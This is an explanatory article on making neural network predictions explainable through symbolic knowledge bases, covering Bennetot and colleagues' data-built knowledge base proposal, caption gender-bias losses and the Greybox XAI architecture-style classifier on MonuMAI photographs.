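# Explaining neural network predictions with a symbolic knowledge base built from the training data

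## Neural networks, knowledge bases and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote for it. Networks recognise images, process language and support decisions in medicine and finance, but they rarely supply reasons. A network that labels a photograph "Gothic" returns only the label, perhaps with a probability. Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s instead drew conclusions from facts and rules that people had written down, and they could list the rules behind each conclusion. Researchers have been trying to combine the two approaches for decades. One way is to pair a network with explicit facts and rules drawn from its training data, so that each prediction comes with a stated reason.

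### What the weights of a network contain

Inside a network, an input such as the pixels of a photograph passes through layer after layer of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions, until a score for each possible answer comes out. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights. Large networks have millions of them, and the largest have trillions. Nobody chooses them one by one. During training a program runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights, over and over, towards values that make the right labels more probable. If $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\theta$ the full set of weights, the aim of training is to find

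$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

the weights under which the $N$ correct labels are jointly most probable. Only the predictions enter this formula. Two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score, even if a person could follow one of them and not the other.

It is tempting to blame the opacity on the fact that weights are numbers, but that can't be the whole story. Consider logistic regression, a small statistical model, and let its inputs be named parts of a building, with $z_j = 1$ if part $j$ is present and $z_j = 0$ if it is absent. For each style the model adds up the weights of the parts that are present, then turns the totals into probabilities:

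$$P(\text{style } k \mid z) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j \theta_{k,j} z_j\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(\sum_j \theta_{m,j} z_j\right)}.$$

If the weight connecting "pointed arch" to "Gothic" is much larger than those connecting it to the other styles, we can read that weight as a reason, because it means a pointed arch counts heavily towards Gothic.

The weights of an image network can't be read this way. The earliest ones multiply the brightness of single pixels, and the later ones multiply combinations of earlier combinations, which have no names. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano point out that what a network has learned is spread across many weights, and that the stacked nonlinear layers make small changes interact in complex ways. They add that a large network can rely on correlations that predict the label but mean nothing to the people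 who use it. Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022), in *Greybox XAI*, mention an image-captioning program that came to treat any person in an office as a man because its training photographs showed too few women in offices. No single weight marks that mistake, so an engineer could not find it by reading them all. Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, describe the knowledge in a trained network as "not directly accessible for analysis, reuse, or improvement".

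### A knowledge base about building styles

A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts and rules that a program can query. A reasoner is a program that applies the rules to the facts to draw conclusions. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) gives a simple example. If the knowledge base contains the fact that Julia is a mother and the rule that all mothers are parents, a reasoner concludes that Julia is a parent, even though nobody entered that fact.

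A more useful example is MonuMAI, a University of Granada project that collected photographs of historic facades, most of them from smartphones. Art experts labelled each photograph with one of four styles (Gothic, Renaissance, Baroque or Hispanic-Muslim) and marked the parts of the building that indicate its style. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 1,092 photographs and 4,583 marked parts of fourteen kinds, including 322 pointed arches. In the experts' scheme, the pointed arch is typical only of Gothic, while the rounded arch is typical of both Renaissance and Baroque.

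Bennetot and colleagues store knowledge of this sort as triples. A triple consists of a subject, a predicate and an object, like a bare sentence. It is the basic unit of the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for exchanging data on the web. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) introduces the format. Three triples are enough to show a piece of reasoning about one photograph.

| Role | Triple | In words |
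|---|---|---|
| General statement | (Pointed Arch, isPartOf, Gothic Monument) | A pointed arch is part of a Gothic monument |
| Fact about one image | (Photo 1, hasAttributes, Pointed Arch) | Photo 1 shows a pointed arch |
| Conclusion | (Photo 1, hasLabel, Gothic Monument) | Photo 1 shows a Gothic monument |

The general statement belongs to the TBox (terminological box), and the fact about Photo 1 belongs to the ABox (assertional box). Together they make up the knowledge base. Both names come from description logic, a family of formal languages for writing knowledge bases. *An Introduction to Description Logic*, by Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, compares the TBox to a database's schema, which defines its structure, and the ABox to the database's data.

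As it stands, though, the conclusion in the table doesn't follow. A door is also part of a Gothic monument, and nobody would infer the style of a building from the presence of a door. The reasoner needs a rule that runs from the part to the whole, which in the notation of description logic looks like this:

$$\exists\,\text{hasAttributes}.\text{PointedArch} \sqsubseteq \text{GothicMonument}$$

In words, anything with at least one pointed arch is a Gothic monument. Given this rule and the fact about Photo 1, the conclusion is certain. The predicate "isPartOf" does not rule out pointed arches in other styles. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use a different predicate, "isTypicalOf", which is closer to the rule. For a rounded arch, the experts' scheme supports only a weaker rule, that the building is Renaissance or Baroque. Deciding between them requires another element, such as a twisted "Solomonic"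 column, which is typical only of Baroque.

Strict rules of this kind are brittle. Bennetot and colleagues warn that builders altered many monuments over the centuries, so one facade can have parts from several styles, and that a photograph may not show the part that identifies the style. A facade might, for example, have both a pointed arch and a Solomonic column. One rule classifies it as Gothic and another as Baroque, and if the TBox also states that no monument has two styles, the knowledge base contradicts itself. If the ABox records no distinctive part, the reasoner draws no conclusion, because description logic treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. A network returns an answer in both situations, often a good one, but can't give the reason for it.

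### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

There are two broad ways to explain a machine's output. An engineer can choose a model that people can follow, which researchers call transparent or interpretable by design, or can use a separate method to explain an opaque model's output afterwards, which they call post hoc explanation. MYCIN, an early medical program, was transparent because it could show a doctor which rules had led to a diagnosis.

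Bennetot and colleagues adopt a scale of transparency on which the lowest grade requires only that a user can understand the procedure that leads from input to output. A higher grade requires that every input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own, and the highest requires a model small enough for a person to work through as a whole. It is hard to grade a model from its type alone. A logistic regression over fifteen named parts of a building plausibly reaches the highest grade, but one over a million pixels does not, because it has far too many inputs and they no longer mean anything to a reader.

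LIME, a widely used post hoc method, works roughly as follows for an image. It divides the photograph into patches and makes many altered copies, each with some of the patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the predictions. Then it fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and presents the patch with the largest weight in the linear model as the explanation. Much of the method's appeal is that it works on almost any network. Bennetot and colleagues object that the explanation describes the linear model, whose predictions may match the network's on images close to the photograph even if it reaches them in a different way. The objection doesn't show that any given explanation is wrong, only that matching predictions can't establish that it is right.

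The boundary between post hoc and transparent methods is not firm. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) collects definitions from the literature and finds that they disagree. Some researchers reserve "post hoc" for methods that ignore the inside of the model, so a picture of what a network's layers respond to counts as transparency. Others allow a method to be both post hoc and transparent if it gives an intuitive account of the model's weights. Under either definition, systems that join a network to a knowledge base tend to have parts on both sides of the boundary. For example, if a network detects arches and a short list of rules uses them to name the architectural style, the step from arches to style is transparent, but the step from pixels to arches remains opaque.

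### Opaque, interpretable, comprehensible and truly explainable systems

A different classification, from the position paper *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* by Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), has had more influence on the pairing of networks with knowledge bases. They first counted words such as "explain" in the proceedings of machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science conferences from 2007 to 2016, and looked at which words appeared nearby. These tended to concern features and examples in language processing, and methods and algorithms in machine learning. The counts show little more than that the fields use the word differently. The classification is a proposal about how to use terms, so its value depends on whether its distinctions are useful.

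An opaque system does not show how it produces its output. The reason may be technical, as with a deep network, or commercial, as when a company licenses out a program but keeps its workings secret.

In an interpretable system, a user can study the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs, for example by comparing the weights in a regression. This is close to transparency by design. Doran and colleagues add that interpretability requires some technical understanding from the user, so a model that is interpretable to a statistician may not be interpretable to someone without that knowledge.

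A comprehensible system accompanies its output with symbols, usually words or pictures, that a user can relate to the input. For the facade in Photo 1, it might return "Gothic" together with "pointed arch" and "trefoil arch". The system's mechanism can be entirely opaque. Users have to connect the symbols to the answer themselves, using what they know about architecture.

Doran and colleagues use the example of a doctor to show that interpretable and comprehensible systems serve different people. Patients hear a diagnosis and a few high-level indicators from their tests, so for them the doctor is like a comprehensible system. The doctor's colleagues can be given the technical argument from symptoms and results to diagnosis and check it, which makes the doctor more like an interpretable system. The example also leads Doran and colleagues to doubt that an explanation should always be complete,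 because a doctor may simplify or leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment.

Doran and colleagues found that neither kind of system provides the explanation itself. Both "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves", because a person still has to put together the line of reasoning, and people with different background knowledge will put together different ones. Two analysts who see "Gothic", "pointed arch" and "trefoil arch" may explain the system's answer differently, with nothing in the output to decide between them. Doran and colleagues thought this dangerous where decisions have serious consequences. They proposed a fourth kind of system, which they called truly explainable, with a built-in reasoner. The network outputs its symbols, a knowledge base holds the relations between the concepts those symbols stand for, and the reasoner deduces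 how the symbols bear on the decision. The output for Photo 1 would be something like "Gothic, because the facade has a pointed arch, and any monument with a pointed arch is Gothic".

That explanation is better for users, and they all receive the same one, but it may not be true of the network. The deduction shows that the answer follows from the symbols and the knowledge base, while the network may have reached it another way. For this reason, Bennetot and colleagues proposed in 2019 to fill the knowledge base from the training data. A logical format also does not guarantee that an explanation is easy to understand, since a single rule can have forty conditions. Stan and colleagues stress that comprehensibility depends on the size of the rule set, the form of the rules and how a system presents them.

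### Moving knowledge into a network and out again

The idea of placing a reasoner beside a network belongs to an older research programme, neural-symbolic integration, much of which Bader and Hitzler summarise as a cycle. It begins with people's existing, perhaps incomplete, knowledge of a task, expressed in symbolic form. Researchers insert this knowledge into a network, either by setting its structure and weights to match the rules or, in later work, by adding a penalty to the training objective for answers that break them. Training on raw data then adjusts the weights, so the network can refine the initial rules and learn regularities that nobody had written down. Finally, an extraction method derives readable rules from the trained network, which people can inspect or correct before the next round. Extraction can lose knowledge, however. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in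 *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, report that for one type of deep network, extracting rules from the first layer was fast and effective, while extracting them from higher layers reduced accuracy.

The value of pairing a neural network with a knowledge base depends on two questions. The first is whether a network whose predictions are explained through a knowledge base can be as accurate as one without explanations, when the explanations must give the actual reasons for the predictions. Engineers have often assumed that a model people can follow must predict less well, though some researchers call that trade-off a myth, and Bennetot and colleagues expected in 2019 that a pairing could keep state-of-the-art performance. The second question is how to encode a knowledge base in a network's weights, structure or training. Bennetot and colleagues say only that using a knowledge base to influence a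 network "raises some questions". The hardest of these is whether anyone can write a knowledge base into the weights so that the network's predictions conform to it and the network still performs well on new inputs.

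## The argument for building the knowledge base from the training data

The reasoner in Doran and colleagues' truly explainable system uses an external knowledge base, written by experts or taken from another outside source. In a short paper for a 2019 workshop on neural-symbolic learning, Bennetot and colleagues argued instead for a knowledge base that a program derives from the network's training data or from the trained network itself. They believed this would give "the most faithful explanation of how the model actually works".

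### What an external knowledge base can explain

Suppose a network detects a pointed arch in a facade and labels the building Baroque. The experts' knowledge base contains the rule that any monument with a pointed arch is Gothic, so the reasoner deduces Gothic. If the knowledge base is correct, as Bennetot and colleagues assume, the network has made a mistake somewhere between the arch and the label. A developer would want to know that, but the deduction doesn't show why the network chose Baroque. And if the network had chosen Gothic, the deduction would have been the same whether the network relied on the arch or on the colour of the stone. Bennetot and colleagues write that the deduction explains "what the black box should have learned, and not what it actually learned".

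One solution is to discard the network's label and let the reasoner answer from the detected parts. The explanation then matches the answer because the system reached the answer by that deduction. Bennetot and colleagues rejected this option because it explains what to conclude from a pointed arch but not why the network detected one, and because it leaves much of the network's power unused. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues later measured a similar loss on the MonuMAI photographs. Adding up the detected parts typical of each style in the experts' scheme and choosing the style with the highest total gave the right style 54.79% of the time. A small trained classifier working from detected parts got 86.8%. Some of the gap must come from the crudeness of the scheme, which records the styles each part is typical of but not how heavily the part should count.

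A table in the 2019 paper classifies the options by the source of the knowledge base and by the component that gives the final answer.

| | External knowledge base | Knowledge base from the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoner gives the final answer** | Does not explain the network or reveal its reasoning mistakes | Explains the network and reveals its reasoning mistakes |
| **Network gives the final answer** | Does not explain the network, but reveals its reasoning mistakes | No separate verdict |

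Their proposal is in the top right cell. Ordinary rule extraction is in the bottom right, where the network still gives the answers and the rules are used to explain them. The verdict in the top left cell seems too harsh. When the reasoner gives the answer, its deduction accurately explains the step from parts to style, and only the step from pixels to parts remains unexplained. Rules extracted from a network also leave that step unexplained if they start from named parts.

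### Two requirements and a retrained network

Bennetot and colleagues derive two requirements from this comparison. The knowledge base must emerge from the network, so that it expresses in symbols what the network learned. The symbolic part must then constrain the network to improve the network's predictions.

To meet both, they propose training one network in the usual way and extracting symbolic rules from it. A developer then trains a second network under those rules by changing its starting weights, settings or loss function (the quantity that training reduces). The reasoner takes the second network's predictions, looks up the relevant rules and gives the final output with an explanation.

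The two requirements conflict. Rules that accurately describe what the original network learned will include its mistakes. If one rule is that anyone near a park bench is a senior, a network retrained to follow it will repeat the mistake, so the developer has to train against the rule to improve the network. The rule itself contains no sign that it is wrong. Bennetot and colleagues don't discuss this conflict in general terms, but their worked example contains an answer of sorts, which they adopted from earlier work on gender in image captions.

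### Gender bias in image captions

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that write one-sentence descriptions of photographs. It used images from MSCOCO, a large public collection in which each photograph has five human-written captions. In the subset used, photographs of men outnumbered photographs of women by about three to one. Networks trained on such data tend to guess gender from the surroundings. Of the captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans used a male word, compared with 81% of those written by an ordinary network. Showing the network equal numbers of images of women and men during training barely changed its error rate, perhaps because particular objects still appeared more often with one gender.

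Burns and colleagues added two terms to the loss function. For the first, they filled in the outline of the person in the photograph with the average colour and penalised any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman", since the network has no proper basis for preferring either word when the person is hidden. The second term uses the full photograph and penalises the network when the wrong gender word is probable relative to the right one. Both penalties can be low while "person" has a high probability. They intended this, because a neutral word is better than a wrong guess.

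The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.83% to 7.02%, and from 19.30% to 8.10% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the improvement came from photographs of women, which the ordinary network captioned with a male word 34% of the time and the new one 13%. But the new network still used a male word in 65% of its captions that mentioned a person and a motorcycle. When the person was hidden, it wrote about twice as many captions about men as about women.

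### From two words to a list

Bennetot and colleagues generalise the two terms from "man" and "woman" to any set of words that a network might confuse because of context. They propose to find these sets by word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. In their example, the set for "person" contains "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior". They call "person" a class and the four words its subclasses, and the knowledge base is made up of such groupings. If seniors appear with park benches more often than young adults do in the training photographs, the network may write "senior" whenever it detects a bench. The aim is to stop it favouring any of the four words unless the person's appearance shows which one is right.

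Let $B$ be the set of interchangeable words and $J$ the number of words in it. For a photograph $I'$ with the person hidden, the confusion term is

$$C = \sum_{b \in B} \left( p(b \mid I') - \frac{1}{J} \right)^2,$$

where $p(b \mid I')$ is the probability that the network gives to word $b$ as the next word of the caption. With four words, the target for each is 0.25. If the network gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the term is $0.45^2 + 3 \times 0.15^2 = 0.27$. If it gives each of them 0.25, the term is 0.

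For the full photograph $I$, when the correct word is $b_j$, the confidence term is

$$F_j = \frac{\sum_{b \in B,\, b \neq b_j} p(b \mid I)}{p(b_j \mid I) + \epsilon},$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Despite its name, it measures a lack of confidence in the right word. With the same four probabilities, it is $0.3 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$ if the correct word is the one at 0.7, and $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$ if the correct word is one of the others. The full loss adds both terms, with adjustable weights, to the usual penalty for getting the remaining words of the caption wrong.

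The change from two words to a list introduced a problem. Burns and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two gender words with each other, so a network could keep their confusion term low by giving both words a low probability and writing "person". The new term compares each word's probability with $1/J$, and it reaches zero only if the four probabilities sum to 1. A network that is certain of "person" gives each of the four words a probability of 0, and the resulting penalty is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, almost as high as the 0.27 for the lopsided guess. Training on masked photographs therefore discourages the cautious answer. Human captions that say "person" encourage it, so the effect may be modest in practice. Comparing each word's probability with the average of the four instead of with $1/J$ would remove the effect.

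The list also contains no word for a woman or a girl, so the two terms would not address the errors that Burns and colleagues studied. The list may be only an illustration, but similarity of context can't guarantee that a list is complete or that its words exclude each other. If the human caption calls a man a "senior", the confidence term penalises the network for giving "man" a high probability, although both words are correct.

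### "Confident" and "confused" explanations

The explanation depends on which word the network writes. If it writes a subclass such as "man", the reasoner reports a confident state. The explanation is roughly that the system recognised a person, that according to the knowledge base a person can be a man, a teenager, a boy or a senior, and that the system is confident because it could determine which. If the network writes "person", the reasoner reports a confused state.

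This may warn a user that the network couldn't settle on a specific word, but it doesn't meet Bennetot and colleagues' standard for an explanation. They rely on Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, which found that a good explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another and depends more on causes than on probabilities. The explanation here doesn't identify anything in the photograph that led the network to write "man" rather than "senior". If the network had guessed "senior" from a bench, the explanation would have had the same form, with no mention of the bench. The knowledge base groups words and has no entry linking benches to seniors, so a developer can't use it to find the bias.

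A user also can't learn from the word "confident" how sure the network was. A network that chooses the most probable word would write "man" even if it gave "man" a probability of 0.3, the other three words 0.2 each and "person" 0.1, and the reasoner would still report confidence. The example also differs from the proposal in the table. It belongs in the bottom right cell because the network writes the caption and the reasoner supplies only the explanation.

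### Describing the data and describing the network

The 2019 paper describes the knowledge as coming "from the data" in some passages and "from a first black box" in others. Bennetot and colleagues seem to treat these sources as the same, but the motorcycle figures show that they can differ widely. A knowledge base compiled from the human captions would record a male word in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 81% for one compiled from the network's captions. Explanations based on the human captions would therefore describe an association half as strong as the one in the network's output.

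This kind of exaggeration is common in captioning networks. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) removed the gender words from captions and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. After they adjusted for differences in vocabulary, the classifier scored higher on the machine captions than on human captions of the same photographs for all nine networks they tested.

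Training data also contain regularities that a network never uses. If every Gothic building in a collection has a pointed arch and is made of grey stone, a network may learn to recognise the stone instead of the arch. A rule about arches would then fit the data without describing how the network classifies buildings. Word embedding doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the embedded words come from the training captions, the resulting list describes how people write captions, and a program could produce it without any network.

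Extracting the rules from the trained network closes this gap, at least where the extraction is accurate, but the rules become outdated when the network is retrained, because retraining is meant to change its behavior. Unless the developer extracts the rules again, users will receive explanations of a network that no longer makes the predictions.

Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a system close to the 2019 design, except that theirs extracts the rules again. They trained networks to classify photographs of places, such as streets and desert roads, and recorded which filters in the last stage of the network were active for each photograph. Each filter responds to some visual pattern. A rule-learning program turned these records into if-then rules, and they named each filter after the objects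 it responded to. One rule used visible sky as evidence for a desert road. They judged this a bad reason and retrained the network with a penalty on filters that resembled the sky filters. They repeated the extraction every five passes through the training data because a network that has stopped using one kind of sky may start using another.

The rules gave the final answers in this system, as in the top right cell of the table. Across six small sets, each with two or three kinds of place, the share of photographs that the rules classified using an unwanted concept fell by 58% on average.

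### Errors that a data-built knowledge base repeats

Padalkar and colleagues saw from the extracted rules that the network relied on the sky, but they had to judge for themselves that it shouldn't, and they chose the wanted and unwanted concepts for every class by hand. Other systems that correct a network through its explanations also need human judgement. In *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), a user who sees that a model relies on the colour grey can write one rule declaring grey irrelevant to every class, and retraining with that rule corrects the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert decides whether to keep or remove each learned concept before the model is retrained.

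The design by Bennetot and colleagues also relies on outside judgement, although they present the absence of expert knowledge from their explanations as a strength. Someone has to decide that the pixels inside the person's outline are proper evidence for "senior" and that the bench is not, and the masks apply that decision during training. The equal target of $1/J$ is another judgement, because the words are not equally common in the data. Burns and colleagues stressed the role of human judgement and noted that their network could still infer gender from clothing, which may be inappropriate in some applications.

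So an external knowledge base has a use that a data-built one can't replace. In 2021 Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, whose lead author had also worked on the 2019 paper, used the experts' scheme of building styles to find and penalise bad reasons during training. They calculated how much each detected part had contributed to each style, using SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The experts' scheme gives a part the value +1 for a style it is typical of and −1 for any other. If $K$ is this value and $S$ is the contribution of a detected part, the error is

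$$\beta = \max(0, -K \times S).$$

For example, a pointed arch that contributes 0.3 towards Baroque has $K = -1$ and an error of 0.3. In the version that worked best, the largest such error in a photograph increases that photograph's weight in training the part detector. A score that counts disagreements between the network's reasons and the experts' scheme fell from 0.93 to 0.55. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.2%, which is too small a change to mean much. Two versions with a steeper penalty reached 88.6% accuracy, but the disagreements increased.

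A knowledge base extracted from the same network would have recorded the link between pointed arches and Baroque as another rule. It would have matched the network faithfully, so there would have been no disagreement to detect. An external knowledge base can be used to detect such errors, but only in matters that its authors thought to include, and they can be wrong. A developer who wants both to describe a network and to correct it probably needs both kinds.

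### The claim that performance does not suffer

Bennetot and colleagues thought their design might even improve performance. They argued that explanations help developers correct bias in the training data, notice small changes to an input that could flip a prediction, and check that only meaningful variables affect the output. These are reasons to expect a more robust network, but accuracy on ordinary test data could still fall. A bench can be a good clue to age in photographs like those in the training set, and a network that ignores it loses that clue. The paper reports no experiment and leaves the evaluation to future work.

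The closest evidence from related systems is mixed. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, a standard measure of caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3. For photographs of men, the share of captions with the correct gender fell from 75% to 59%, mainly because the network used more gender-neutral words. Padalkar and colleagues' system kept comparable accuracy on all three datasets with two kinds of place, but lost accuracy on two of the three datasets with three kinds.

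The bias was also harder to remove than the error rates suggested. When Hirota and colleagues retested Burns and colleagues' method, gender errors fell from 12.9% to 7.7%, much as before. But their measure of how far a network exaggerates the bias in human captions rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine networks. They suggest that a network trained to predict gender correctly also produces other words it associates with that gender, even for things that aren't in the photograph. Using a different measure, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) found that the method reduced bias in predicting gender from the activity but increased bias in predicting the activity from gender. The losses in the 2019 proposal could have the same problem, since they apply only to the interchangeable words and not to the rest of the caption.

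In 2022, Bennetot and colleagues built and tested a complete system, Greybox XAI. They still extracted the knowledge base from the dataset, but no longer required it to constrain the network. Instead, they used it to train a transparent model and trained the network independently. The system's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether retraining a network under its own extracted rules would have worked.

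## One complete system, Greybox XAI, and its measured accuracy

Greybox XAI classifies a photograph in two steps. A deep network, the attribute detector, lists the nameable parts it finds. A logistic regression, the transparent classifier, then uses only that list to choose a class. Bennetot and colleagues tested the system on the MonuMAI facades and on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and compared it with ordinary networks that go straight from pixels to a class. Greybox XAI was slightly less accurate than the three strongest of these networks.

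### Photographs with labelled parts

Most image collections pair each photograph with a class. Greybox XAI also needs a record of the attributes visible in each photograph, so every training example has three parts: an image $x_i$, an attribute annotation $s_i$ and a class $y_i$. (These are triples of data, unlike the subject-predicate-object triples of a knowledge base.)

Few collections supply all three. *WikiChurches* (2021), which introduced a large set of church photographs, named MonuMAI as the only other collection with both style labels and boxes around distinctive parts. *MonuMAI* (Lamas, Tabik and colleagues, 2020) presented the collection with a phone app and MonuNet, a light network for recognising styles. The full release has 1,514 photographs, according to *MonuMAI-Open Data*, a page by DaSCI, the Andalusian data science institute that publishes the collection. Three experts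 marked 6,650 parts of fifteen kinds in these photographs. DaSCI's *OD-MonuMAI* lists 516 Baroque, 359 Gothic, 327 Hispanic-Muslim and 312 Renaissance photographs.

Studies have used different versions of the dataset, which affects the comparisons below. In 2021, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,092 photographs with fourteen kinds of part, without the Gothic pinnacle. Bennetot and colleagues used about 1,500 photographs with all fifteen kinds. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the size as 908 photographs, which may be only the training portion, since 908 is 60% of 1,514.

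PASCAL-Part adds outlines of object parts to an older collection of photographs with twenty classes, such as bird, bus and sofa. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues kept only the photographs with a single labelled object, which left 1,448 photographs and 44 kinds of part. The parts are poorly suited to this kind of system. Cows and sheep have the same nine parts, and cars and buses the same seven, so a list of parts can distinguish the classes in each pair only by which parts happen to be visible. For sofas, chairs, boats and dining tables, the only part is the object itself, so an explanation based on parts would be circular.

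### Where the knowledge base comes from

Bennetot and colleagues describe a simple procedure for extracting the knowledge base, in which a program reads each photograph's annotation and lists the different attributes in it. The program then writes one triple for the photograph's class, another for its attributes, and a general statement for each attribute, such as (Pointed Arch, isPartOf, Gothic Monument). They present this as automatic, although their list of training steps begins with extracting the attributes "manually".

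Applied literally to MonuMAI, the procedure would produce a messy set of general statements. A single Gothic facade with a rounded arch from a later rebuilding would add the triple (Rounded Arch, isPartOf, Gothic Monument). The published knowledge base is much tidier, with eighteen general statements. They link twelve attributes to one style each and three attributes (the rounded arch, the lintelled doorway and the porthole) to both Baroque and Renaissance. Apart from the Gothic pinnacle, these pairings match the experts' 2021 scheme, and Bennetot and colleagues write that they built the knowledge base on the expert knowledge of the dataset. This part of the knowledge base is therefore external. Experts also chose the fifteen attributes because they indicate style, and drew every box.

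However, the eighteen general statements do not affect the predictions, because the regression learns only from the attribute lists and styles of individual photographs. The weights it learns are the part of the system that is built from the data. Bennetot and colleagues intend the regression to describe the dataset more closely than the knowledge base does, and in one respect it clearly does. The experts link the triangular pediment to Renaissance as firmly as they link the horseshoe arch to Hispanic-Muslim, and an isPartOf triple cannot record how useful an attribute is for predicting a style. But Bennetot and colleagues call the triangular pediment "almost useless in the prediction", since none of its weights in the regression is larger than 0.03 in either direction.

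### From pixels to a yes-or-no list

The attribute detector is DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns every pixel of a photograph to a category. Its encoder, here the standard 101-layer image network ResNet-101, compresses the photograph into a coarse grid of features, and its decoder expands the grid into a full map of categories. Some filters skip pixels at regular intervals, which lets them cover a wide area without more weights.

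A network of this type normally learns from exact outlines, but MonuMAI has only boxes. Bennetot and colleagues therefore labeled every pixel inside a box as the part in that box, and every other pixel as background. Where boxes overlapped, they assigned the shared pixels to the smallest box, so that a small part inside a large one would not disappear. As a result, the trained detector marks parts as rough squares. This does no harm, because the next step discards shape and position.

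In that step a program reduces the map to one number per attribute:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any pixel has label } j \text{ with confidence above a threshold,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An element detected in one pixel counts the same as one detected in 3,000, and one pointed arch counts the same as ten. The detector can therefore miss most of the arches on a facade without changing the list, as long as it finds one. But if it confidently mislabels a small patch of wall as a horseshoe arch, it adds a horseshoe arch to the list.

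The reduction also affects training. Training programs adjust a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. Here a small change in a weight usually leaves every 0 and 1 as it was, so the regression's mistakes can't be used to correct the detector. Bennetot and colleagues train the two models separately instead. The regression learns to predict styles from the annotators' lists, and the detector learns to reproduce the annotators' boxes from the photographs. They then fix both sets of weights and join the models. If $g$ is the detector, including the reduction to a list, and $h$ is the regression, with weights $\theta_g$ and $\theta_h$, the complete system is

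$$f(x_i) = h\big(g(x_i, \theta_g), \theta_h\big).$$

Training the detector and the regression separately has two drawbacks. Training optimizes the detector to match the annotated areas rather than to produce the correct attribute list that the regression needs. And the regression learns only from the annotators' lists, so it can't learn to give less weight to attributes the detector often gets wrong.

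### The regression and its sentence

For MonuMAI, the regression uses a table of sixty weights, one for each combination of fifteen attributes and four styles. For each style, it adds up the weights of the detected attributes, then chooses the style with the highest total. Bennetot and colleagues also tried a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the attributes as independent of one another once the style is known. Using the annotators' lists, naive Bayes reached 94.32% accuracy and the regression reached 97.65%.

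A template turns the calculation into a sentence explaining that the image represents a certain class because certain attributes are present, with the weight that connects each attribute to the class. The map from the detector shows where the attributes are. A user can also switch any value in the list between 1 and 0 and recalculate the totals to see what the system would have predicted.

This explanation is more direct than one from LIME, which describes a substitute model, because the weights in the sentence are the numbers the regression added up. But the detector remains opaque, so Bennetot and colleagues describe the whole system as "a transparent classifier that uses input features from an opaque detector".

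### One prediction worked through

Suppose the detector finds a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole in a facade, and nothing else. These are the three attributes that the experts assign to both Baroque and Renaissance. Bennetot and colleagues give their weights:

| Attribute | Weight for Baroque | Weight for Renaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 |
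| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **0.30** | **0.06** |

Baroque has the higher total. If these are the regression's raw weights, and it adds no constant (an intercept) to each style's total, the odds of Baroque against Renaissance are

$$\frac{\exp(0.30)}{\exp(0.06)} = \exp(0.24) \approx 1.27.$$

Excluding the other two styles, that is a probability of about 56% for Baroque and 44% for Renaissance. The user reads that the facade is Baroque because it has a rounded arch, a lintelled doorway and a porthole, with weights of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.10. The sentence is true but leaves out the Renaissance weights, so the user can't tell how close the decision was. The experts' scheme would support only "Baroque or Renaissance". Bennetot and colleagues point out the same problem and suggest that a person may need to check such cases. The higher probability for Baroque may partly reflect the collection,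 which has 516 Baroque photographs and 312 Renaissance ones.

One more attribute, such as a Solomonic column, can make the answer much clearer. Its weight of −0.36 would lower the Renaissance total from 0.06 to −0.30. This would raise the odds of Baroque to about 1.8 to 1, even before adding the column's weight for Baroque.

The published weights are also hard to reconcile with the regression's accuracy. The experts' scheme would classify a facade with a rounded arch and a triangular pediment as Renaissance, but the regression would classify it as Baroque. No weight for the pediment exceeds 0.03 in size, so the Renaissance total is at most 0.04 and the Baroque total at least 0.10. The strongest sign of Renaissance is the serliana, an arched opening between two narrower flat-topped ones, with a weight of 0.14. But the collection has only 77 serlianas, so at least three-quarters of the Renaissance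 photographs don't have one. Bennetot and colleagues admit that the system may struggle to recognise Renaissance buildings without a serliana.

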